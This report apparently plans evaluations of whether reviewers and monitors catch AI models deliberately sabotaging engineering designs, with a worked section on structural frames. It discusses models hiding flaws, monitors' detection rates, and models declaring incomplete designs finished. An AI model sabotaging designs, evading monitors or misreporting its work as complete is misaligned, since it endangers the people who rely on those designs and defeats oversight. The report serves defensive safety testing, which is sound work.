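# Choosing engineering domains and sandboxes for design sabotage evaluations

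## What a design sabotage evaluation is and what it needs from its environment

An engineering design is a description exact enough for someone else to build from, such as the list of beams and joints in a steel frame or the code that defines a chip. Language models now produce designs with the software that engineers use. Design sabotage is deliberately putting a flaw in a design and presenting the design as sound. A design sabotage evaluation tests whether reviewers can find such flaws in models' designs. To run one, evaluators need a branch of engineering to set tasks in and a sandbox, which is an isolated computer environment where the model works with its engineering tools.

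Models are not yet good at engineering, but they are already capable enough for the question to matter. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,301 tasks across 26 professional engineering programs. Seven leading models were tested on a sample of 306 tasks, and the strongest, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100. An engineer who receives a design from such a model may just as well get a faulty one as a usable one.

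### Why look for deliberate flaws

Engineering review exists mainly to catch accidents. Two worries motivate testing whether it also catches deliberate sabotage. The first is that the model itself might undermine the work. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) compared AI testing with site inspections at nuclear power stations and flight tests of new aircraft, and warned of models that could mislead their users or subvert the systems that oversee them. The second is that someone might tamper with a model during development so that it carries a hidden objective into use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this risk but adds that nobody has established whether such tampering is feasible in practice.

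Neither source reports a case of a model sabotaging an engineering design, so the argument rests on what could happen and the damage it would do. A fair objection is that someone downstream would catch the bad part anyway. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) address this objection for accidental flaws in mechanical parts in *Done Is Not Correct*. They concede much of it, because a ring of bolt holes in the wrong place fails the inspection of the first part made. But some workshops treat the digital model as the specification, so the inspector compares the part with the wrong geometry, finds that they match, and passes it.

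It is hard to tell from a finished file whether a flaw was intentional, so evaluators need separate terms for flaws with different origins. A seeded flaw is one that the evaluators put into a design so that they know the right answer. An honest error is a flaw left by a model that was trying to do the task well. A silent failure is a valid-looking design that its author declares finished although it misses at least one requirement. Both sabotage and honest error can produce a silent failure, since the term describes only the outcome.

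Silent failures are common even among models not suspected of sabotage. Rodrigues and colleagues gave four models 13 mechanical design tasks, three times each. The models delivered silent failures in 22 of 156 attempts (14.1%) when they worked in a single pass without feedback. When they had to see measurements of the final part before claiming completion, the count fell to 5 of 156 (3.2%). An evaluation that counted every bad design as sabotage would wrongly flag honest models at about those rates. In one of the five remaining failures, the bore of a bushing (a sleeve that lines a hole) stopped halfway through. The model wrote in its final reply that the bore was half the required length, then declared the part done. This was probably carelessness, but a saboteur could have delivered the same file.

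### The audit test

In an audit test, evaluators collect sound and flawed designs and ask a monitor to tell them apart. The monitor is a language model that reads a design, and sometimes the record of how it was made, and reports how suspicious the design is. Evaluators plant the flaws themselves, so they do not have to wait for a model to misbehave. The test measures how well the monitor distinguishes flawed designs from sound ones, but it does not measure how often a designing model would sabotage its work.

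The closest precedent comes from outside physical engineering. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published Auditing Sabotage Bench in 2026, which consists of nine machine-learning codebases together with sabotaged variants of them. Auditors receive a codebase and have to judge whether somebody has sabotaged it, and where. The best model auditor reached an AUROC of 0.77. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random flawed design as more suspect than a random sound one. In symbols, with s for the monitor's suspicion score and ties counted as half,

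AUROC = P(s(flawed) > s(sound)) + ½ · P(s(flawed) = s(sound)).

A monitor that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. At 0.77, the auditor ranks the pair correctly about 77 times in 100, well above guessing but well below what anyone would want before construction. The same auditor located and fixed the flaw on its first guess in 42% of cases. Human auditors assisted by a language model did somewhat worse, at 0.68 and 38%.

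An engineer who knows only that a design ranks as suspicious must still search all of it to find what needs fixing.

Much of the auditors' trouble came from harmless oddities in honest code. Real work is full of unusual choices that break nothing, and an auditor looking for sabotage tends to find them. The sound designs in an audit test therefore have to come from real or realistic work, oddities included. Tidying them up would make the monitor look more accurate than it is.

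False alarms look like the larger problem in chip code too. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of hardware code. Of the 12 models, 11 missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the models rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct modules. If a reviewer reads a thousand modules and ten are flawed, it will catch nearly all ten but also reject between about 20 and 584 sound ones. At the high end, the people checking the alarms would soon stop checking. *RTLReviewBench* also reports that artificially mutated code makes reviewers look safer than they are on the same designs, which is a concern for anyone planning to seed flaws by machine.

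Some evaluators show the monitor two versions side by side. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used 1,858 pairs of machine-learning experiment plans, one faithful to a published paper and the other containing a deliberately added methodological flaw. The median edit changed 2% of the text. A model earned credit for a pair only if it picked the sound plan in both orders of presentation, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The best models scored 78–79%. Some models' choices depended heavily on the order. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single presentations but in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

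That study excluded items that its panel of models found easy, which lowers the accuracy scores. Human reviewers also judged only an estimated 86% of the items valid, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. The paired format has a further weakness for engineering, because a working reviewer rarely has a sound version of the same design for comparison.

### The agent test

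In an agent test, a model does design work and evaluators examine what it delivers. If they don't tell the model to sabotage the design, they learn something about its tendency to do so. If they instruct it to leave a requirement unmet, they are testing the reviewers again, but with flaws the model chose rather than flaws from the evaluators' list.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has run the first kind of agent test on AI research tasks. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company, doing work such as generating training data or choosing a monitor. Each scenario included opportunities for sabotage. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the activity, whether the work threatened to replace the model doing it, and whether a user was present. They found no sabotage by any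 of the models. A language-model grader flagged some runs, but when people read a subset of the flagged transcripts, all of those they read were false positives.

That result is only partly reassuring. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage only where it was confident of escaping notice, and models that recognise they are being tested make the result harder still to interpret. They also found their grader hard to tune because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune it on. A null result from an untested detector is weak evidence, so an agent test also needs seeded flaws. Evaluators can mix designs with known flaws into the model's own output and check whether the monitor catches them.

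A set of files with trustworthy labels can be enough for an audit test, but an agent test needs engineering software that runs.

### One run, step by step

A run begins with the brief, which is the written task. Each requirement in the brief should correspond to something a program can measure and should have only one possible reading. In a study by Rodrigues and colleagues, a mechanical engineer marked 81 parts without seeing the automatic grader's verdicts and disagreed with the grader on 14. Ten of those disagreements came from a single L-shaped bracket whose brief could be read as asking for a base either 40 mm or 48 mm deep. In a sabotage evaluation, this kind of ambiguity makes an honest reading of the brief look like a planted flaw.

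The environment also has to supply tools. In Gao and colleagues' benchmark, each run starts from a clean copy of a Windows or Ubuntu virtual machine, with the input files in place and, for nearly all tasks, the engineering software installed. The model types commands or operates the screen with a mouse and keyboard. Most tasks allow 100 turns by command line or 200 by screen, and at most five hours. The UK institute had a second language model invent the tools' responses instead of running real software, which is a reasonable shortcut for office-like research work. It would not work for engineering, because unless the stress in a beam is actually calculated, neither the designer nor the evaluator knows whether the beam holds.

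The model can run visible checks, which are tests available to the designer during the work. One example is a design-rule check, which compares a circuit-board layout with the manufacturer's limits on spacing and width. Engineers rely on such feedback, and a sandbox without it would produce far more honest errors than real practice does. Rodrigues and colleagues set a useful limit on this feedback by showing each model the measured dimensions of the part it had built, but never the tolerances or the grader's pass marks.

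The run ends when the model declares itself finished, gives up or reaches a limit, and whatever it has saved becomes the submission. This usually includes a native file, which stores the design in the engineering tool's own format. The evaluators' programs have to be able to open that file, and the monitor needs a version it can read. Some native files are plain text and others are binary, so the choice of engineering field greatly affects how easily the programs and the monitor can read the submission.

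Then the evaluators apply held-out checks, tests that only they run and that decide whether the design meets the brief. A design usually has to meet every requirement to pass. Gao and colleagues give each criterion a value φ of 1 if the design meets it and 0 if it does not, and for most tasks the score is the product φ₁ × φ₂ × … × φ_K, so a design that misses one criterion scores 0. The held-out checks must cover requirements that the visible checks leave out, because otherwise a design that passes the visible checks will also pass the held-out ones.

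Held-out checks also have gaps. In the study by Rodrigues and colleagues, one model drew an 8 mm plate with four holes only 5 mm deep, and the original grader passed the plate because it did not measure hole depth. When the researchers tightened the grader and regraded 519 stored attempts, 18 verdicts changed from pass to fail, 17 of them silent failures, and none changed from fail to pass. Testing a checker on known cases before relying on it is a sensible precaution, and Gao and colleagues did so with reference solutions, other valid solutions and intentionally flawed submissions. The practice is also used outside AI safety. *Engineering as Code* (2026), a proposal for writing designs as machine-checkable text, tests its rule checker on deliberately injected violations and counts both the violations caught and the false positives.

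The last component is the monitor's verdict, which includes a suspicion score and, preferably, the location and nature of the flaw. Asking for the location guards against verdicts that are right by luck. In *RTLReviewBench*, some reviewers correctly called a module buggy but cited a defect that did not exist. Evaluators compare the verdict with the held-out results and the list of seeded flaws. In an agent test, a design that fails a held-out check without a seeded flaw remains hard to judge.

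The record of the work helps only partly with that case. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave models pairs of problems, one consistent and one flawed, that differed in a single datum or premise. On 14 of 30 flawed versions, Claude Sonnet 5 ran the check that exposed the flaw but still drew the wrong conclusion. A record showing that a model had evidence of a flaw therefore doesn't prove that it left the flaw there deliberately. Evaluators also need to know how often the same model fails the same tasks when it has no reason to sabotage them. This baseline would be high for the two strongest models in Gao and colleagues' benchmark, where 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs and 74% of Claude Opus 5's ended with the model declaring the job complete.

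### The five candidate fields

Structural frames are the beams and columns that carry a building's loads. Engineers model them as members, supports and forces, then analyse the model by computer. Printed circuit boards hold electronic components and connect them with copper tracks, according to a schematic and a physical layout. Register-transfer-level chip design uses code to specify how a digital chip moves and transforms data from one clock tick to the next. Mechanical CAD (computer-aided design) defines the three-dimensional shape of parts and how they fit together. Chemical process flowsheets show the units of a plant and the streams between them. *Context is all you need* (2026) notes that chemical engineers have simulated these flowsheets by computer for more than 50 years.

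As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published a sabotage evaluation of AI-produced designs in any of these fields. An older security literature covers malicious changes by human attackers and untrusted suppliers. It is deepest for chips, where *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses a dataset of more than 17,000 designs. For circuit boards, there is at least *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020), built on ten open-source boards. For manufactured parts, *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) includes CAD software among the targets of attack, and *SAMS* (2026) looks for malicious alterations in 3D-printing files. No comparable collection has turned up for structural frames or chemical flowsheets, so evaluators who choose either will have to seed and validate every flaw themselves.

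## How to measure whether a domain is suitable

A promising domain can still make a poor test if the checking program misses flaws or if models cannot do the work even when they try. Evaluators can look for both problems with a pilot study of perhaps a hundred designs before building the full environment.

Five criteria matter when judging whether a domain is suitable. Realism is how closely the tasks resemble a working project. Checkability is how reliably a program can decide whether a design meets its brief. Readability is how well a monitor understands the design files. Transfer is how well results hold for real engineering work. Finally, models must be able to do the honest task. If they usually fail at it, nearly every design is bad and sabotage makes little difference to design quality.

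A workable pilot set is 50 designs that a practising engineer has approved, plus a copy of each with one deliberate flaw. For each flawed copy, the evaluators record which requirement the design no longer meets. The same 100 files can then test both the checking program and the monitor.

### Realism

Evaluators can measure realism by comparing the pilot tasks with a finished project from a firm or an open-source repository. No single score for realism is sensible, so they compare several features separately. They can measure size by counting beams, components, process units or lines of code. The tasks should use the same tools as the project, and file types that a colleague on the project could open. Evaluators should also list every person or program that examines a design between the designer's last edit and construction.

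Existing benchmarks do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks in nine domains. Each task has a reference design that meets all the requirements and a program that evaluates the model's design, typically by simulation. Some of the simulators are tools that engineers use in practice. However, the briefs average only 779 tokens (about a page), and the model answers by filling in named fields with parameters or code instead of saving a native file. Gao and colleagues require native files from professional software, but their experts drew tasks from user guides, forums and textbooks, where exercises tend to be smaller than engineering projects. The mechanical tasks of Rodrigues and colleagues are all single parts rather than assemblies, with about nine checks each.

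More realistic tasks usually produce fewer usable designs. In Gao and colleagues' benchmark, only 3.6% of runs succeeded on tasks that passed work from one program to another. Evaluators who require a whole project workflow from the start may have almost nothing to review. It seems better to keep the files and the size realistic but limit each task to one program.

Counts also miss details that an engineer would notice at once, such as part names that are too tidy. An easy supplement is to mix pilot designs with project designs, remove the labels and ask engineers which are which. If they can tell the designs apart much better than chance, their reasons are a list of things to fix.

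### Checkability

For each flawed copy, the evaluators run the visible checks and the held-out checks and record both results.

| Visible checks | Held-out checks | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | The designer's own tools already expose the flaw |
| Pass | Fail | The flaw is real and a reviewer has something to find |
| Pass | Pass | The held-out checks miss the flaw, or the design still meets the requirement |
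| Fail | Pass | The held-out checks lack a rule that the visible checks contain |

Suppose that, of the 50 flawed copies, 12 fail both the visible and the held-out checks, 33 fail only the held-out checks, one fails only the visible checks, and four pass both. The held-out checks then catch 45 of the 50 flaws, or 90%. The test is worth running because of the 33 copies that only the held-out checks reject. Without such copies, anyone could find every flaw by rerunning the designer's tools, and a monitor would add nothing.

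Several benchmarks suggest that designs commonly pass a basic check and then fail a more demanding one. In *HWE-Bench* (2026), which covers circuit-board schematics, models' average pass rate fell from 71.84% on static rule checks to 58.65% in dynamic simulation. Those averages don't show how many individual designs passed the rule checks and then failed the simulation, so a pilot has to record results for each design. *OceanCoder* (2026) tests programs that build simulation models for ocean engineering. Every program that passes must also have run, so subtracting the pass rate from the share that ran gives the exact share that ran and then failed. That share includes both engineering failures and mundane ones, such as a file that will not reload, so the pilot should also log the reason for each failure.

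The gap can also arise when the visible check covers only part of the brief. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model routes nine light-carrying channels across a board. The model can run a program that checks spacing and bend radius, but the score depends on the cost of the routes. In one case the model stopped once its layout passed the check, although a legal layout can still score poorly.

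A held-out check should measure what the design does rather than how closely it resembles a reference. *SimuVerity* (2026), a benchmark of 101 tasks in the simulation program Simulink, includes simulated scenarios meant to catch models that match the reference but perform badly.

Next, the evaluators run the held-out checks on the 50 approved designs and count false alarms. As with a monitor's false alarms, even a low rate matters when most designs are sound. Let p be the true share of flawed designs, m the share of flawed designs that the checker misses and f the share of sound designs that it wrongly rejects. The measured failure rate is

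measured rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose the true failure rate p is 14%, and the checker misses a fraction m = 10% of failures and wrongly flags a fraction f = 5% of sound designs. The measured failure rate is then 16.9%. If p is 3%, the same checker gives a measured rate of about 7.6%, more than double the true rate. These errors also multiply any real rise in failures by 1 − m − f, so a 10-point rise appears as 8.5 points.

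If the checker catches all 50 flaws, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, because the 95% upper limit after no misses in n trials is roughly 3/n. The same limit applies to false alarms.

Rodrigues and colleagues required every reference solution to pass all its checks before they scored any model. In the blind marking described earlier, the engineer overturned four of the 62 verdicts outside the ambiguous bracket, each time accepting a part that the grader had rejected. Using the engineer's verdicts for those parts would lower the silent-failure rate from 14.1% to 12.8% for models working in a single pass. The engineer was a co-author and the only rater, so a pilot would do better with two engineers from outside the team.

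Rodrigues and colleagues also regraded their stored parts with wider and narrower tolerances, which needed no new runs. Halving every tolerance changed no verdict, and cutting them to a quarter raised the number of single-pass silent failures from 22 to 33. When the tolerances were quadrupled, seven of the original 22 passed, so most of the 22 were gross errors, such as a missing recess. If a pilot's verdicts change with a small shift in tolerance, its flaws are borderline and engineers will argue about the answer key.

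### Readability

A monitor can miss a flaw because it misreads the file, never looks in the right place, or misjudges what it finds there. Converting the file to another format may prevent misreading, but it won't improve the monitor's judgement. Three rounds of questions about the same designs can distinguish these causes.

The evaluators begin by asking the monitor factual questions about a design file, such as how thick the base plate is, which beams meet at joint 12, or how many bits wide a register is. A short program can extract the correct answers from the file. Some answers are easy to guess from convention, so the evaluators should also ask the questions without the file and see how much accuracy drops. They should repeat the questions for each available format, including the native file, a text export and a rendered picture. Even a text file can be hard to read, since a circuit-board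 layout saved as text may consist mostly of coordinates. The questions must cover the quantities that the requirements mention, or a monitor that can count parts but not read dimensions will look competent.

In the next step, unguided review, the monitor receives the brief and one design, then gives a suspicion score and a location for any flaw. Each flawed copy matches its sound original in everything except the flaw, so the monitor can't use size or drafting style to identify it. The monitor should still see the designs one at a time. The evaluators then compute the AUROC. With 50 sound and 50 flawed designs, an AUROC of 0.77, the best result in Auditing Sabotage Bench, has a margin of error of about ±0.09 by the usual approximation. That is precise enough to distinguish a useful monitor from one that guesses, but not to rank two decent monitors.

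In guided review, the evaluators also tell the monitor where to look and which requirement to check, for example whether beam 14 stays within its bending limit. They must give the same guidance with the sound original, because otherwise the monitor could identify a flawed design just from the fact that it came with guidance.

Suppose a monitor answers 95% of the factual questions correctly, and its AUROC rises from 0.60 unguided to 0.90 with guidance. It can read and judge the files but has trouble finding the relevant parts on its own. If its AUROC stays at 0.60 with guidance, it has trouble judging what it reads. A monitor that answers only 55% of the factual questions correctly has trouble reading the files, and evaluators can learn little about its engineering judgement from its review scores until they find a better format for the files.

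Some evidence suggests that judgement will be the weak point. In the impossible-problem study described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 often ran the check that exposed a flaw and still drew the wrong conclusion. Guo and colleagues classified the design failures of three models from 2025 and found that roughly 55–67% came from missing domain knowledge and broken constraints, and at most 9% from arithmetic errors. However, those three models were creating designs, and reviewing them may draw on different strengths.

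### Whether models can do the honest task

EngDesign shows how poorly models initially performed on engineering design tasks. Guo and colleagues ran 12 models three times on each task, and OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, at 34.38%. Every model scored 0% on analog chip design. In the domains closest to the candidate fields, the best pass rates were 50% for structures, 47% for digital hardware and 29% for mechanical systems. The nine domains do not include circuit-board layout or chemical processing.

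With feedback, o3 did considerably better, reaching almost 60% on a subset of 71 tasks after ten rounds in which it saw its previous design and the evaluation results. It still could not solve the analog chip tasks. A sabotage evaluation could not give the model this feedback, because the results would come from the held-out check. The model's honest pass rate would probably lie between its rates with and without feedback.

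Newer scores are higher but hard to compare with the old ones. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) reports an average score of 65.4 out of 100 for GPT-5.2 on 92 EngDesign tasks, using software that let the model watch simulations as they ran. Without any tools, the same model scored 51.9. These averages include partial credit, so neither is comparable to o3's 34.38% pass rate. The study's list of domains has no category for analog chips, so it is unclear whether models still score zero there. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, used 61 of the tasks, and Yu and colleagues used 67, partly because many of the others need commercial software such as MATLAB or Cadence. There appears to be no newer pass rate on all 101 tasks.

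These later studies do show how much the result depends on the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools and control code around a model. Xia and colleagues raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on EngDesign by 4.9 points by revising only its harness. In the engineering part of their study, Yu and colleagues revised a harness on EngDesign and then continued on *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a set of 47 engineering tasks that uses industrial-grade simulators and has safeguards against gaming the evaluator. On the half of the tasks held back for testing, harness changes alone raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 39.1 to 47.0 out of 100. Each figure comes from one optimisation run, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, a pilot needs the same model and harness as the final evaluation, because a pass rate from a different harness may be several points off.

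A good overall average can also hide tasks that are too hard to be useful. In *OceanCoder*, a model passed only 1.75% of 76 tasks in a category labelled engineering context, and 3.51% after further reinforcement learning. Evaluators can estimate how many runs they need by dividing the number of sound designs they want by the pass rate. Collecting 50 sound designs takes roughly 145 runs at a 34% pass rate and about 1,400 at 3.6%.

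However, a low pass rate does not by itself make sabotage hard to see. In Rodrigues and colleagues' main comparison, 151 of the 468 attempts failed, but 95 of those never produced a valid part, so nobody would mistake them for sound designs. The pilot should therefore record successes, open failures such as these, and silent failures separately, because only silent failures look like sabotage.

### Honest errors and the number of runs

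An agent test might compare ordinary runs with runs in which the model has an apparent reason to sabotage the work. The evaluators look for a rise in silent failures from an honest baseline p₁ to a higher rate p₂. The standard approximation for the number of runs needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test raises a false alarm about one time in 20 when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real rise of this size four times in five.

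The mechanical CAD study found a baseline of about 14%, so for a 10-point rise, p₁ is 0.14 and p₂ is 0.24. The bracket comes to 0.1204 + 0.1824 = 0.3028, and n is about 238 runs per condition. When models had to see measurements first, the same study found a 3% baseline, which makes the bracket 0.0291 + 0.1131 = 0.1422 and n about 112. The approximation is rough at that baseline because evaluators would expect only three or four failures, and a more cautious version of the formula gives about 130. Smaller effects require far more runs. A five-point rise needs about 860 runs per condition from a 14% baseline and about 320 from 3%.

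In the single-pass runs, models delivered a correct part 64% of the time. To raise silent failures by 10 points, a model would have to spoil about one in six of the designs it would otherwise have got right. A null result from 238 runs does not rule out a model that sabotages designs less often than that.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. Rodrigues and colleagues report an interval of 9.5–20.4% for the 14.1% rate when they treat every run as independent, and 5.8–24.4% when they allow for similarity within tasks. The wider interval corresponds to about 2.9 times the variance, which would raise the number of runs needed from 238 to nearly 700. Using the same tasks in both conditions offsets part of this increase. Their interval for the difference between conditions implies a multiplier of about 1.6, or about 380 runs. Both multipliers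 are rough because they come from only 13 tasks.

For a fixed number of runs, using more tasks gives a more precise estimate than repeating each task more often. A common formula for the variance multiplier is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how alike those runs are. Twelve runs per task and a multiplier of 2.9 imply a ρ of about 0.17. With the same ρ, three runs per task would give a multiplier of about 1.35.

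Evaluators need a baseline from the same model, tasks and rules as the test itself, so they cannot simply borrow the 14% or the 3%. The single-pass rate ranged from 8% to 21% across the four models. The sandbox's rules also mattered. When models received measurements but could declare a part finished without seeing those of its final version, they delivered 14 silent failures in 156 attempts, compared with five when they had to see them. The difference is statistically marginal (p = 0.056), and some of the runs were three months apart. Even so, requiring a model to look at its final measurements takes little effort, and a lower baseline reduces the number of runs needed.

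### Transfer

A pilot cannot measure whether its results transfer to real projects, because that takes evidence from outside the evaluation. The evaluators can still write down beforehand what transfer would require. The monitor would have to separate flawed designs from sound ones about as well on a working project's files as it did on the pilot's. The seeded flaws would have to be about as hard to find as those a sabotaging model would choose. Designs that fail the held-out check would have to be worse when built than designs that pass.

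The ranking of two review methods in the sandbox is more likely to hold in a design office than any particular failure rate. Rodrigues and colleagues found that mandatory measurement reduced silent failures at every tolerance they tried, and also after they removed the ambiguous bracket. They warn against applying the failure rates themselves, which did change, to a different mix of tasks.

### The order of the tests

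Checkability should be measured first because the other measurements need a reliable way to tell which designs are flawed. A domain is unsuitable if, after reasonable repairs, the held-out checks still miss many of the flaws or reject approved designs about as often as honest models fail. It is also unsuitable if no seeded flaw passes the visible checks and fails the held-out ones. The pilot designs should be about the size planned for the full evaluation, since a checker that works on a ten-beam frame may not work on a building.

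Evaluators next measure how models perform on the honest task. The domain is unsuitable for an agent test if models almost never succeed, or if they fail silently so often that evaluators cannot complete enough runs. Evaluators can still run an audit test using designs made by people.

The factual questions come next. A field fails them only if no format, native or converted, lets the monitor read the quantities in the requirements. Poor scores in the unguided or guided review should not count against a field, because the purpose of the evaluation is to find out how well monitors review designs, and a field where they do badly may most need testing.

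The next step is to rank the remaining fields by realism. A field should be excluded at this step only if its tasks had to be simplified to classroom exercises before the checker or the models could handle them. Transfer is the last criterion, and the results of a pilot are not a reason to reject a field on it.

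## Structural frames

A structural brief gives a building's layout, the loads it must carry and the applicable building code. The designer chooses a size and material for each member (a beam or column) so that the frame is strong and stiff enough to satisfy the code. Steel and concrete cost money, so designers look for members that exceed the code's requirements only slightly. A modest error in the loads can therefore make an unsafe frame look safe.

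### The files

OpenSeesPy is a Python library that runs OpenSees, an open-source program for structural analysis. An OpenSeesPy script builds a frame from commands that define nodes (points with coordinates), elements (the members between them), supports and loads. A structured model holds this information as labelled data. The system in *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first wrote bay widths, storey heights, node coordinates and material properties into a structured model, stored as plain text, then turned that model into a script.

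Drawings often come as DXF files, which store lines, labels and dimensions in an open text format. A building information model is a 3D model whose objects carry data such as their type and material.

The analysis program reads the script or structured model, but builders work from the drawings. A beam can have one size in the analysis and another on the drawings, and a checker that opens only the analysis file will miss the difference.

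### From model to verdict

Finite-element analysis, which engineers also use for machine parts, divides a structure into simple elements whose stiffness the program can calculate. The program combines these stiffnesses into a matrix K, collects the loads in a list F, and solves

K u = F

for u, the movements of the nodes. From the movements it works out the forces and bending moments in each member.

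A code check compares those results with limits. The checker in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares stress with the strength of the material and tests whether truss members in compression are too slender. It also limits deflection to 1/250 of the span for a simply supported beam and 1/300 for a frame.

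Suppose a brief asks for a 6 m floor beam that rests freely on a support at each end. The floor has a design load of 5 kN/m² and the beams are 4 m apart, so each metre of beam carries 20 kN. The largest bending moment is at midspan:

M = wL²/8 = 20 × 6²/8 = 90 kNm.

The designer picks a section with a modulus (a measure of how well its shape resists bending) of 300 cm³. In steel that yields at 275 MPa, the section resists 300 cm³ × 275 MPa = 82.5 kNm, provided the floor keeps the beam from buckling sideways. The utilisation (demand divided by resistance) is 90/82.5 = 1.09. Anything above 1 fails, so the beam needs a modulus of at least 327 cm³.

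Now suppose the structural model uses a load of 15 kN/m, as it would if someone had assumed beams 3 m apart. The moment drops to 67.5 kNm, and the solver correctly reports a utilisation of 0.82 for that load. Rerunning the designer's file gives 0.82 again and proves little, because the mistake is a difference between the model and the brief. The checker has to rebuild the loads from the brief, apply them to the submitted frame and analyse it again.

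A quick preliminary test is to add up the forces at the supports, which should total 120 kN in this case but total only 90 kN in the faulty model. Matching totals would not show that the loads are in the right places, so the full rebuild is still necessary.

The beam must also meet a deflection limit. A steel section with this modulus is typically about 250 mm deep and would sag about 43 mm under 20 kN/m or 32 mm under 15 kN/m. The limit of 1/250 of the span allows 24 mm, so the beam would fail under either load. Codes often check deflection under lower, everyday loads, which would reduce both sag figures. Evaluators should run every check on a seeded design before they record which requirements it fails.

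### Where the errors arise

The solver is rarely the least reliable part of a structural sandbox. Luo and colleagues tested OpenSeesPy on ten standard cases before using it to judge designs. Its results for four simple beams were within 1% of textbook formulas. For the other six cases, most of the reference values came from models in ANSYS, a commercial analysis program. The differences were below 2% for continuous beams and trusses and below 3% for frames.

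*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used stricter checks on the reference answers for StructureClaw-Bench, a benchmark of 150 structural-engineering scenarios released in July 2026. The team solved each OpenSees reference model at least twice, reordering the members and loads and changing the solution method the second time. They kept an answer only if the runs agreed almost exactly and the forces balanced. They also confirmed all 53 standard two-dimensional models with an independent solver.

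A third of the scenarios are complete written requests, a third contain problems such as missing or contradictory information, and a third start from an image or DXF file. Where a scenario calls for an analysis, the nodes, elements and loads in the submitted model must match those in a reference model one to one. Supports must be identical, node positions must agree within 5 cm, and section properties and load sizes must agree within 5%. The displacements, support reactions and member forces must then agree with the reference results, within 1% for OpenSees. This tighter limit can catch errors that the 5% limit allows. If every load were 4% too low, the loads would pass, but the support reactions would also be 4% low and fail.

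Qin and colleagues ran nine language models three times on each of the 50 complete written requests, in two modes. In generic mode, the models had only general structural guidance and the requested type of analysis. The full workflow added specialised guidance and more validation.

| Stage reached | Generic mode | Full workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Model file has enough nodes and elements | 87.0% | 93.7% |
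| Analysis produced results | 63.4% | 92.3% |
| Model matches the reference | 25.0% | 84.1% |
| Analysis results also match | 24.4% | 83.6% |
| All requirements of the scenario met | 22.0% | 82.9% |

Generic mode would have looked about four times as reliable as it was if runs had been judged only by whether a model file existed, as in the top row. In at least 519 of its 1,350 runs, the solver produced results for a structure that did not match the reference. The model did match in 337 runs, and the results also matched in 329 of those. Most of the errors were in describing the structure, as in the beam with the wrong load. The full workflow did much better, but it differed from generic mode in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which differences helped.

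Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a valid model can fail strict matching, for instance because it divides the same beam into a different number of elements. Strict matching also works better when the task describes the whole structure than when it asks the designer to choose the members. A checker for design tasks could match the parts the brief fixes, such as the layout, supports and loads, then accept the designer's member sizes and run the code checks on them.

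Luo and colleagues tested such code checks on 44 beams, trusses and frames. They compared a single prompt, one agent with tools, and a team of five agents, none of which sent failed checks back to the model for repair. All three baselines produced compliant designs in 56.8% of runs. When the five-agent system returned each violation to the model, with its size and a suggested direction of change, compliance rose to 98.6%. Compliance for frames rose from 0% to 93.3%. All six runs that still failed involved frames, because the system could change the member sizes but not the layout. The system marked all six designs as failed.

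(One table in the study lists eight simply supported beams as undersized at the start, while another shows all 12 passing without repair. The second agrees with the 56.8% total.)

However, the same check guided the repair of the designs and scored them, so the 98.6% does not show how many would pass if someone rebuilt the loads from the brief. In normal use, a person confirms a preview of the dimensions, supports and loads before the analysis. The experiments used scripted replies instead, so a misread load could have gone unnoticed.

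The baselines also used much more material than some designs needed. The lowest safety factor in each design averaged about 10, even though 43% of runs violated the code somewhere. A brief for a sabotage evaluation should limit the frame's weight, because otherwise a designer can pass most checks by oversizing every member.

Structural frames are easy to check if the brief states the loads precisely. The solvers are accurate, and checking the strength and deflection of ordinary members is arithmetic. Checking compliance with a whole building code is much harder to automate. Luo and colleagues cover only flat structures that respond in proportion to their loads, under two Chinese standards, and Qin and colleagues do not claim to check full code compliance.

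### Scripts and drawings

In the beam example, a monitor with access to the script can read the 15 kN/m load and compare it with the brief. The same error could be harder to find in a drawing, which may not show the load.

No published test appears to compare how well models read the same frame as a script and as a drawing. The closest comparison is in StructureClaw-Bench, where models had to rebuild a structure from a file and then analyse it. They succeeded in 68.5% of attempts with DXF files and 46.7% with images. The two groups contained different structures, so Qin and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the format.

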